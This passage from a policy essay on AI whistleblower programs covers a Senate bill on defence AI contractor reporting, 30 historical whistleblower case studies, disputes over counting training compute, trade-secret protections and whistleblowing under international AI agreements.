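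A new Senate bill, S. 5601, would create a risk of false records tied more closely to contracts. It would direct the secretary of defense to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The bill covers companies that have at least $100 million in defence AI contracts and either are major developers or use a major developer's model (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would submit this information with each bid and certify it again at least every 90 days.

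An employee who knew that such a certificate was false would have a case much like the one over MORSECORP's security score. But the list of required information does not include training compute, so the bill would do more to expose false security records than a false token count. The sponsors introduced the bill on September 29, 2026, and it went to a committee.

The Justice Department announced another program in 2024 that pays informants part of what it collects through forfeiture. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that informants must have taken no part in the crime and have no other relevant financial incentive to disclose it. A company can still earn a presumption that the department will not prosecute if it reports itself within 120 days of an employee's internal complaint, even if the employee went to the department first. A civil penalty in California involves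 no federal forfeiture, so reporting an understated compute total would earn an informant nothing under this program unless the understatement was part of a federal crime.

### Thirty earlier cases

Little research deals with AI whistleblowers directly. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and on the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They usually spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, relying mainly on interviews and press reports, and recorded 58 facts about it. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before any of the AI laws discussed here.

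Beri and Baker acknowledge the sample's limits. It contains only people whose reports had some effect, so it can't show what separates them from people the authorities ignored. It also favours famous cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers tried to remain anonymous, but people who succeed in staying anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample is also small enough that each person makes up more than 3 percent of it.

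The 30 cases are particularly weak evidence about rewards. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, and money from outside their organization was an apparent motive for only five. Beri and Baker's advice to pay at least as much as the SEC therefore depends mostly on economic theory, experiments and the record of existing programs, and the cases neither confirm nor contradict it.

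At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fairly quick for a fraud lasting several years, but a 100-day training run could be over and the model on sale before such a report arrived. Checking a tip about compute would then depend on logs the company had not yet deleted. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. An engineer might have the same doubt about an agency where nobody can read a training log, which is why Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have technical experts available.

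### Disputed counts and trade secrets

Unlike in the example, honest developers may disagree about what to count. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from how well they scored. One engineer might include the operations used to produce the answers, while another counts only those used to learn from them. Engineers may also disagree about whether to count abandoned runs, or the operations another model used to write training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, counting all of them would greatly overstate the number of operations.

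These differences matter most near the threshold. The developer in the example could get below 10^26 by leaving out 1.7 trillion tokens, less than 5 percent of the total, and an omission that small could easily reflect an honest disagreement. Omitting eight trillion would be harder to explain, though the developer could still claim that the last stage produced a different model. A regulator would want evidence of intent, such as a message telling staff to get the number under the threshold or a second, higher count that the developer used for its own planning.

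Clearer rules for counting compute would make tips more useful, because an engineer could then tell an error from a lie. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office should advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report. Such advice would also reduce mistaken tips. It is especially valuable for compute records, because an informant who misunderstands the definition could lose a career by reporting a lawful total.

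Companies also have a legitimate worry about trade secrets. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights and methods by hiring the rival's employees. A reward could make informants more tempted to take too much, since having more documents improves their chance of payment. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already offers a reasonable compromise. It lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

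A compute tip fits this exception well because the informant needs token counts, chip-hours and correspondence about the reported total, but not the model weights or details of the training method. An award program could reduce payment to anyone who took much more than the tip required. However, the exception mentions only American officials, so an engineer in California who sent the same records to the European AI Office might not be protected. An EU reward could therefore lead informants into legal trouble at home unless they found a lawyer first.

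### Agreements between countries

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) includes confidential whistleblower reporting as one way to find out whether a country is breaking an international agreement to limit AI development. Baker is also one of the two researchers behind the 30 case studies. Under the proposal, inspectors would meet every employee for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not identify the informant. Employees whom the authorities do not watch closely might report through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

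Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards and cite the SEC's program, which pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties collected. But a government that trains a forbidden model in secret is unlikely to pay a fine, so such an award would probably be zero, however large the violation. Another country or an international body would have to pay a fixed sum from its own budget and verify the report first, since a rival government could gain from a false accusation.

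An engineer who reports a company may lose a job and some equity, but one who reports a state project could go to prison, and relatives who stay behind could suffer too. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help the authorities with criminal cases. Many informants would value a safe place to live more than the reward, but a visa helps only those who can leave their country.

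A government can also choose who learns about a secret project and watch them more closely than a company could. It might divide the work so that the engineers who run the chips don't know the total or what the country has declared to inspectors. An informant might then only be able to report that a certain building contains more chips than the country admits. Inspectors could check this by visiting the building, if the agreement allowed them in.
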